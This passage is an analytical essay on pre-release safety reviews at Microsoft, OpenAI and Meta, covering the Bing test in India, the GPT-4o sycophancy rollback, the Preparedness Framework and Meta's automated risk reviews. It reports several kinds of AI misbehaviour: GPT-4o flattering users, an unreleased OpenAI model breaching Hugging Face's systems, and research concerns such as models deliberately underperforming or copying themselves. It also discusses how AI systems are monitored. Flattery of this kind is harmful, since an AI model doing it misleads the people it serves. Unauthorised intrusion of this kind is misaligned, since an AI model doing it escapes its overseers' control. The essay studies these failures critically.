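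The limit makes sense because Bing sent the model the recent conversation along with each new prompt, so a strange reply became part of the material for the next one. Length would matter even without this effect. If the chance of a first bizarre reply is $q$ at every turn, the chance of at least one in $n$ turns is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5% for a five-turn conversation and 9.5% for one of 100 turns. Drift makes $q$ rise as the conversation continues, which widens the gap further. Testers who held mostly short conversations could easily have missed the problem, and Microsoft did not say how long its simulated conversations were.

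Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that a company can discover some behaviour only outside the laboratory. Microsoft also admitted that people were using Bing for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision", according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. But Microsoft had already tested a version outside the laboratory, and people in India had complained about it in November. A few complaints are weak evidence of how often the chatbot misbehaved, and the Indian conversations may not have been long. Still, Scott's point supports running a live test more than it supports launching after one had produced complaints.

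According to Shaw, the joint reviewers approved the February launch. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning, since reviewers can approve a product that some of their colleagues consider unready. It is unclear whether the reviewers had seen the complaints from India. If Microsoft had not told them about the test there, they may have approved Bing without the most relevant evidence available.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

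The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI relied partly on Altman for news of the joint reviews. According to the summary of Hagey's extract, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, another director, happened to hear about the India test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. It is unclear what Altman knew by then. Hagey's version implies that he knew and kept quiet, but Madhyamam writes that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership. If OpenAI had advised against the test, someone there knew about it, perhaps at a lower level.

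The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In May 2024, Toner publicly explained the decision and complained that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, replied that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the firing. Toner's account can be consistent with that finding, because directors may dismiss a chief executive for misleading them about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous.

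Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, alleged that they had betrayed the company's nonprofit mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

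McCauley gave the court a similar account and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In the press report that Sarkari Forms reposted, she said Altman had wrongly cited the legal department to show that the model needed no review before its launch in India. The mention of India is probably a mistake by McCauley or the reporter, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a year after users in India had complained about Sydney.

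Murati is the best witness on this point because she described a conversation she took part in and then checked. She now runs a competing company, but she did not support Altman's firing. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully.

Her testimony does not by itself establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it was. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side called, said a board could not accept such conduct, but according to Piedmont Exedra, he was assuming that Molo's account was true.

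Altman testified after jurors had heard from Toner and McCauley, Fortune (2026) reported. He said that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. Musk's motives are relevant to the lawsuit but not to whether Altman misdescribed a safety review. In 2024, OpenAI had answered Kokotajlo's group in general terms, saying it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

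### When a test counts as a deployment

Microsoft's summary of the joint rule did not define "release" or "deployment". A product manager could argue that a trial in one country is neither, since it reaches few people and the company can end it at any time. Such trials are also useful, as Google found when it released Bard gradually. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing in public in February 2023. "You have to get it out and test it with people," he said, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

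As with Bard's waiting list, though, a smaller audience does not make the answers any better. Users in India also had less warning than people who joined that list in 2023, because they reportedly did not know they were using GPT-4. Exempting trials would also mean the public could use a new model before the board had reviewed it. Limiting the number of users would not help much, since a company can enlarge a trial gradually. A stricter rule would require review before the model reached anyone outside the two companies who had not agreed to test it. Based on what was reported, that rule would have covered the India test.

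A clearer definition would not have solved the problem of enforcement. At Google, senior executives could overrule the reviewers, but they could also order a product team to stop. No executive had authority over both Microsoft and OpenAI. Once Microsoft had a working copy of GPT-4, OpenAI could object, appeal to whatever the contract said or threaten to hold back the next model. Any serious quarrel would have hurt OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's investment and developed its models on Microsoft's computers. The reported warning about Bing fits this pattern, since Microsoft launched despite OpenAI's advice.

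Microsoft could keep a model out of its own products, but it did not run ChatGPT. If OpenAI's chief executive said that a model needed no joint review, Microsoft's representatives could object only if they found out. In Murati's account, one OpenAI executive checked such a claim by asking another whether it was true.

Kokotajlo thought that safety protocols such as the board rarely slowed anything down. The dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements is some evidence against him. If the board had approved only one of the three, it had either rejected the other two or not yet decided, so it was not approving everything at once. The summary of Hagey's extract doesn't make clear whether OpenAI held those two features back as a result, which would be a better test of the board's power.

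It is unclear whether the board still meets. Microsoft described it as active in October 2023 and expected its process to "evolve over time". The 2026 testimony about the board concerned earlier events. Each company now also has its own rules for its strongest models, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which may have replaced the joint review or may operate alongside it.

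## OpenAI moves from approving applications to testing models

OpenAI's first commercial product was already general-purpose, so the company had no reviews from the classifier era to adapt. In June 2020 it began offering access to GPT-3, a large language model, through an API that let developers send almost any text and get text back. OpenAI nevertheless reviewed GPT-3 much as Google Cloud had reviewed credit scoring, by judging one proposed use at a time. It dropped that approach for most uses in late 2022 and has since mainly tested the models themselves.

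Nearly all the detail about these procedures comes from OpenAI. The exception is the testing of GPT-4o in 2024, where the main account comes from people who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post.

### One application at a time

Developers could experiment with GPT-3 privately, but they needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to the public. According to OpenAI's launch post, reviewers asked, among other things, whether the company supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

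OpenAI's original request form asked for a short video of the application, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers also had to state how much text a user could enter and receive, and describe safeguards such as filters, usage limits or human review of the output. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. This formal sign-off applied to outside developers' products, not OpenAI's own.

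Reviewers were especially wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on releasing models through controlled services, describes how OpenAI sorted uses into three groups. The company generally considered extracting keywords safe, banned spam, and decided case by case on uses such as social media posts. It discouraged open-ended chatbots, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, works through an application that answers questions only from a file of prepared answers. Under OpenAI's guidelines, such an application was "almost-always approvable".

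In effect, developers had to turn a general-purpose model back into a narrow product, which reviewers could then assess by its purpose and users.

Some developers resented the limits on chatbots. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one complained that the rules had changed halfway through a project and made it ineligible. Someone in the thread suspected that OpenAI had banned "non-platonic" replies only to avoid bad publicity. Others gave reasons for caution. A developer in the same thread said that a test chatbot running GPT-3 without a content filter had denied that a racist word was racist. An answer in another thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, said that people might become attached to an open-ended chatbot, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice.

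The best-known refusal involved Samantha, a chatbot that the game developer Jason Rohrer had built on GPT-3. He let people customise it, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity after a newspaper article made the project popular. OpenAI then raised concerns about people training racist or overtly sexual chatbots, and set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, arguing that the conversations were private and took place between a program and consenting adults. OpenAI began to cut off access in September 2021. The company did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, which first reported the dispute.

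By then Samantha had existed for about a year. OpenAI appears to have raised its concerns only after Rohrer asked for more capacity, so the approval process did not reliably identify an open-ended chatbot before people were using it.

### Why OpenAI stopped approving applications

OpenAI also found that it had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. It wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had initially built its rules and detection systems around risks such as misleading political content. It then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

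As part of its application review, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried longer answers with a few customers, it found that the limits made little difference to how often people broke its rules, so asking developers about output length was of little use in the review. OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

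The number of developers was also growing. OpenAI ended its waiting list in November 2021, by which time tens of thousands of developers had used GPT-3, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). If 10,000 of them had each submitted one application in a year, reviewers would have had to decide about 40 every working day. Peter Welinder of OpenAI told Axios that the rate of misuse it had identified was "really, really low", though that rate depends on how much misuse OpenAI could detect.

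Applications still needed approval after the waiting list ended. OpenAI (2021) also banned some content outright, including adult material, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

OpenAI ended pre-launch review in two steps, according to the list of past revisions in its *Usage policies* (2025). From 25 October 2022, developers who followed the rules could launch as soon as they submitted a form, without waiting for a decision. The form also required them to send OpenAI an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped the form and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. In March 2023, OpenAI attributed the end of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring, and a spokesperson said that reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of applications.

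The review may have been useful despite its high approval rate, because developers could read the guidelines first, and some must have narrowed or abandoned a product because they expected a refusal. But OpenAI had a good argument for monitoring, which covers what people do with an application after launch, while a reviewer could assess only what the developer planned. However, monitoring usually finds a harmful use after it has started.

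Three weeks after OpenAI stopped registering applications, it released ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot it had discouraged developers from building. Microsoft continued for more than a year to require customers to register their uses of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI still approves a few uses in advance. Under its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), customers need approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and so do intermediaries that provide access to its models.

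### Testing for catastrophic abilities

After OpenAI stopped reviewing most applications, it needed another basis for deciding whether a model was safe to release. Some of its models went to its joint safety board with Microsoft. In December 2023 it also published a frontier framework, a policy that ties the release of a company's strongest models to capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or carry out AI research. It scored each as Low, Medium, High or Critical.

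| Score after safeguards | Example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | Release it |
| Medium | Helps experts create a known threat | Release it |
| High | Helps someone with basic training create a threat | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Helps anyone create a known threat | Neither |

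Testers first looked for the worst a model could do, using prompts designed to draw out a dangerous ability and versions of the model with extra training for that kind of misuse. They then ran the same tests on a version with safeguards, and OpenAI used this second score to decide whether it could release the model. A High second score in even one category prevented release.

A tester can check whether a model can help make a nerve agent without knowing what customers will build. This solves part of the problem that had made reviews based on intended uses fail. But OpenAI could score only the dangers it had chosen to track, and it described its thresholds as speculative. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's first version, argues that testers should assume other people will get more out of a model than testers can demonstrate, and set thresholds low enough to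 allow for this.

A Preparedness team ran the tests and sent reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. The group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. According to Sumability's brief summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, the group sent its recommendations to the leadership and the board at the same time.

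OpenAI published these rules a month after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Sending recommendations directly to the directors was an improvement, because the previous directors had relied partly on Altman for such information. But his return may have made directors more reluctant to reverse a decision, which would make their power to do so less useful.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person said, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the article.

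The tests took one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline*. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the company had "squeezed" the timing to meet the launch date and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

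OpenAI has also described a much longer period of testing. It reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o for several months.

Both accounts can be true, because the red teamers tested snapshots of the model from different stages of training, while the complaint seems to concern the Preparedness tests near the end. Testing early snapshots can reveal weaknesses in time for developers to fix them, but the results may not hold for the finished model. Tests on the finished model provide better evidence for a release decision, but they are the easiest to rush because they cannot start until it is ready.

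The party invitation suggests that OpenAI expected a good result, though it does not prove that the company would have ignored a bad one. A week also leaves little time to repeat a test with an ambiguous result. The Preparedness team member's remarks are stronger evidence of a problem than the invitation, because the speaker belonged to the team responsible for the tests and partly conceded the complaint.

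### The 2025 version of the framework

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 and kept only the High and Critical levels. Its summary of the changes says High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

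In its 2023 rules, OpenAI promised to retest a model with its safeguards in place and release it only if the score fell to Medium. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model rated High once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they have, and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. The leadership still decides, with oversight from a board committee.

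The new rule is more realistic about filters that sit outside a model. These filters do not reduce what the model can do, so their value depends on how hard they are to evade. But the word "sufficiently" gives executives more room for judgement than a required score does. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the revised text, adds that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

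OpenAI also changed its risk categories, and now tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, it moved some less understood dangers, such as a model replicating itself or deliberately underperforming in tests, to a separate list for research. OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

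OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### The update that flattered users

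OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, eight days after Fortune reported the changes to the framework. The updated model was sycophantic. It praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem.

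The dropped persuasion category would almost certainly not have stopped the update. To score High in it, a model had to be as persuasive as someone who could sway a whole country, but a sycophantic model's answers mostly agree with what people already think.

A week after the rollout, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually detailed account of a failed launch review. It traced the fault to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

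The finished update then went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline tests**, which use fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to a model to judge how it behaves. Some thought this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.
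- **Safety evaluations**, which could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A user trial**, in which a small number of people received the new model. They seemed to like it.

None of these included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, its written guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not made that research part of its release process. Four years earlier, an answer on its forum had given people's attachment to chatbots, a problem closely related to sycophancy, as a reason for refusing them.

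OpenAI therefore had to weigh positive results from users against a vague warning. It launched because of the user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI does not name the person or body that decided.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was flattering users too much. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

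### How good averages outvoted a warning

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow the automated tests and the user trial instead of its expert testers. As with Gemini's historical images, good average results could hide a serious fault in a small share of cases.

Suppose that a share $s$ of conversations are sensitive, for example because someone is angry with a relative or thinking of stopping a medicine. If approval changes by $a$ percentage points in ordinary conversations and by $b$ points in sensitive ones, the overall change is

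$$\Delta = (1-s)a + sb$$

Suppose 2% of conversations are sensitive and the update raises approval by 2 points in the rest. If approval in the sensitive conversations fell by 30 points, average approval would still rise by about 1.4 points. The average would stop rising only if approval in the sensitive conversations fell by at least 98 points.

In practice, approval might not fall, because angry people often like being told they are right. If approval in sensitive conversations rose by 10 points, the overall gain would be about 2.2 points, so harmful flattery would make the update look better. Adding users to the trial would only make OpenAI more confident in the misleading result.

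The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model sycophantic. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, so the trial was not an independent check on the training.

This case alone does not justify letting any expert stop a launch because a model feels wrong, since that rule could also block good updates. If each of ten testers independently objected to 5% of good updates by mistake, about 40% of good updates would draw at least one objection. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well. The warning was probably less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight.

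OpenAI would have done better to delay the update and ask the testers for examples. The fault was common enough for OpenAI to recognise within days of the launch, so a few dozen conversations about anger, doubt and risky plans would probably have exposed it. Reviewers could then have compared the new model with the old one on those conversations, without averaging in the results for coding and mathematics.

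### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI said it would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. It had previously used tests of deception and false statements mostly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try models earlier, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

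The first of these promises matters most because it changes what happens when the evidence conflicts. Extra tests would have caught this fault but might miss others. Early volunteers could help, but people who sign up to test a chatbot may differ from those it is most likely to harm.

OpenAI kept at least part of its promise about testing. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety report included results from a sycophancy test. The published results do not show whether a worse score would have stopped the launch, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has since held back a ChatGPT update because its testers disliked the model's personality.

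In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. This was a bigger step than delaying a ChatGPT update, but the concerns were about hacking, deception and unauthorised access, and the post does not mention flattery.

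### Astra and the limits of a check before release

The pause happened because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had separately found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, whereas its earlier models had reached only High.

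A launch review would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not yet tried to launch the model responsible. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It also widened its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate answers.

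These measures were partly a response to a failure of OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI told reporters that they were part of a broader tightening of standards as well as a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released such a model only if safeguards had brought its score down two levels, to Medium. OpenAI had also changed the threshold. The 2023 version described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while the new version set a lower bar, a model that could do so across many well-protected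 systems. Astra might still have met the alternative test in the 2023 version, which was to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction.

By November OpenAI was applying different safeguards at three stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It confined models to isolated systems during research, tested their alignment and monitored them closely when its own staff used them, and added protection against misuse when it released them to the public.

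## Meta hands much of its risk review to AI

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly wrote their own rules for launch reviews and could change them. Meta has less freedom because its review grew out of settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A legal order requires Meta to review privacy risks before launching a product that uses people's information. Meta also reviewed other risks, such as harm to children. People did almost all of this work until 2025, when the company began to automate most of it.

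The FTC has published its orders, so Meta's legal duties are well documented. NPR, the American public broadcaster, revealed the plan to automate the reviews after obtaining internal documents, and Meta's statements about the plan are not all consistent.

### What the FTC orders require

Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled its first FTC privacy case in 2012. The agency had accused it of letting outside developers see information that users thought they had restricted. In 2019 the US government accused the company of breaking that settlement, after an investigation prompted by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to profile voters. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and follow stricter rules. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, announced in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020)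 that a federal court had approved the deal. The new rules made his post compulsory.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's information. Reviewers must assess the risks to that information, the safeguards, whether users receive enough notice, and whether they give consent where necessary. Meta must record the result, which could be approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

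Products that pose a "material risk" also need a written report. The order's examples include:

- a completely new product that has never had a privacy review
- a material change in how a product collects, uses or shares information
- a product directed to minors
- a product involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information

The report must list any known safeguards that the company decided not to use, with a reason for each. Every quarter, compliance officers send all these reports to the chief executive and an independent assessor, along with a list of every review decision. The FTC can ask for a copy. Only a majority vote of a committee of independent directors can remove a compliance officer, which is more job protection than reviewers at Google, Microsoft or OpenAI are known to have.

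The company must carry out the review but does not have to follow the reviewers' advice, because a review can end in a "decision or recommendation". The law firm Kelley Drye noted that the safeguards slow the launch of products with new privacy risks but do not forbid it.

The order also covers only risks to people's information. Meta uses "integrity" for reviews of problems such as violent content and falsehoods, but in the order the word means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. A chatbot aimed at teenagers would therefore need a written report on the data it collects, but the order does not require anyone to review what the chatbot tells them.

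The order also does not require a person to conduct each review. It names officers responsible for the whole privacy programme, and requires the company to adjust the programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" for controlling risks. Meta could cite that clause to defend automation.

In July 2021 the company submitted the first report by its independent assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, which found that the foundations of the programme were in place but a lot of work remained. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause* cited the assessor's findings and proposed to bar Meta from releasing anything new or modified until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. Meta contested the proposal. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, its lawyer has argued that a federal court, not the FTC,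 has exclusive jurisdiction over the 2020 settlement.

The FTC blacked out the details of the assessor's findings on privacy review before publishing its order. Those findings are probably the best outside evidence of how well Meta's human reviewers did their job, and without them it is hard to say what standard an automated system would have to match.

### The plan to automate 90% of assessments

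Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that, under the process Meta planned to replace, human reviewers assessed whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. An update could not reach billions of users until the reviewers approved it. In practice, Meta's review covered more kinds of harm than the FTC required.

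According to the internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would confirm that it had met the requirements before launching. Microsoft later automated a similar step, but described it as a way to decide how much expert attention a release needs.

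Meta kept manual review for some projects, such as those that posed new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback. But people would no longer review projects by default, and the product team would decide whether to ask them. In a March 2025 post to staff, Protti said that Meta was "empowering product teams". A current employee told NPR that the rollout had sped up in April and May. EMARKETER noted a February report by The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

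An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union. NPR pointed out that EU law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. That law may be enough to explain the exception. Even if Meta expected automated review to be just as careful, it could have doubted that EU regulators would accept it.

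Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", but accepted that automation could streamline reviews if Meta did not push it too far. A former executive, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, expected the faster launches and weaker scrutiny to increase risks.

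Another former employee thought the plan could be self-defeating, because outsiders examine every Meta launch closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic. She said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must check it.

### Whether the automated decisions are low-risk

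Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. According to Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, Meta repeated the distinction when Fortune asked about the plan but did not confirm or deny the details in NPR's report.

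Meta's reply and the documents could both be accurate, although the documents make the reply hard to accept as it stands. They show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and integrity, but considering automation is not the same as adopting it, and not every decision in a sensitive area is risky. For example, it would make sense to automatically clear a change to the colour of a button on teenagers' accounts.

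The FTC order is stricter about young people, though. It lists a product directed to minors as an example of a material risk to privacy, so Meta must at least write a full report on any such product and cannot start by assuming it is low-risk. However, the order does not cover every youth risk that Meta reviews.

A more general problem is that someone has to judge a project's risk before anyone has reviewed it. Under Meta's plan, that judgment depends on a questionnaire and the product team. Specialists are most useful when a project looks harmless to the people building it, but a product team is least likely to send them those projects. A team that changes how Instagram recommends accounts might truthfully report that it collects no new data, without realising that the change will recommend teenagers' accounts to adult strangers. The questionnaire would catch this only if its designers had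 included a question about it.

Meta described the system differently in June 2025, after British charities complained to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that the company now denied using AI to make decisions about risk. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote that month that an internal tool flagged a product's legal and policy requirements but did not make risk decisions, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*.

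These statements might be consistent if the tool followed fixed rules written by Meta's experts. For instance, a team could report that its feature uses location data, and the software would look up the requirements for that data. People would then have made the decision in advance. But if a team can launch once it has met the listed requirements, without a specialist looking at the project, the software that chooses the list in effect decides what the launch needs, even if it is called a tool for flagging requirements.

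### Meta's account in March 2026

Meta gave a fuller public account in March 2026, when Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the company had turned its privacy review into a broader risk review with "AI at its core". Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews each year. Experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start.

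AI now fills in much of that paperwork and identifies the relevant requirements. It also scans proposals and code during development, suggests fixes, and keeps checking that safeguards work after a product changes. In most cases AI makes "a first pass", while experts check for accuracy and focus on new and high-impact problems. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback".

The number of reviews is a good reason to automate some of them. Even 20,000 a year, the lowest figure that "tens of thousands" allows, would be about 80 every working day. If Meta automated 90% of them, people would still have about eight a day to review. That is close to the ten a day that Microsoft's generative AI review receives, although the two companies may count very different things as a review. Specialists could think much harder about each project than if they had to review all 80.

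Checking code could also catch faults that the older reviews missed. The FTC described several in Messenger Kids, a Facebook app for children under 13. The company had promised parents that children could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with other people. One error lasted from June 2018 to July 2019, before the current order took effect. A reviewer who read only a description of the design would have found nothing wrong, but software that compares the code with the promise might have caught the errors.

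Protti did not say whether the experts check every case that AI has passed or only a sample. If they check only a sample, most projects still launch without human review. If they check every case, Meta has not really automated 90% of its decisions, and NPR's report described a plan that the company later softened.

Experts can also miss errors because of the way AI presents a case. A person who fills in a blank form has to ask what data a product uses, but someone given a completed form may only check that the answers look sensible. A missing entry is then much harder to spot than a wrong one. Meta could measure this effect by occasionally giving experts the same project with and without the AI's draft, but Protti described no such test.

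*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), a critique for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argues that AI is "not capable" of identifying new risks because it only reproduces patterns from its training. That is too strong. Microsoft already uses models to find ways of making its products misbehave, and a model can suggest a harm that a tired reviewer has overlooked. A better argument in the critique is that if Meta trains a system on its past approvals, the system will learn what Meta was willing to launch, including products it should have stopped. Meta has not said whether it trains the system this way.

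### The missing error rate

Protti wrote that the programme helps teams address risks "faster and more accurately" and delivers "dramatically better outcomes". The article gives no figures to support either claim. Meta does not appear to have published error rates for its automated or human reviews, the number of automated reviews it audits, or how often experts reverse an automated result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made reviews better or worse.

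The most important error is a false clearance, in which the system passes a project that a careful specialist would have stopped or changed. If Meta ran 30,000 reviews a year, automated 27,000 of them, and the system wrongly cleared one project in 1,000, the result would be 27 harmful launches a year. Auditors who checked a random 5% of the automated cases, or 1,350, would expect to find one or two of those launches and would have about a 26% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with as many as about 60 false clearances a year.

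Meta could get better evidence by checking more of the cases involving children or sensitive data, or by planting test projects with known flaws. Giving the same test projects to human reviewers would also allow a fair comparison. If people missed 20% of the flaws and the system missed 10%, critics would have to reconsider their objections.

The FTC's assessor may eventually have some of this evidence. Every two years it must test how well each part of the privacy programme works, and it must not rely mainly on what Meta's managers tell it. The first assessment ended in April 2021, so if the schedule has held, a new two-year period began in April 2025, as the rollout was speeding up. The assessor's report on that period would be due around June 2027. Meta must send it to the FTC but does not have to publish it, and it would not cover harms outside the order.

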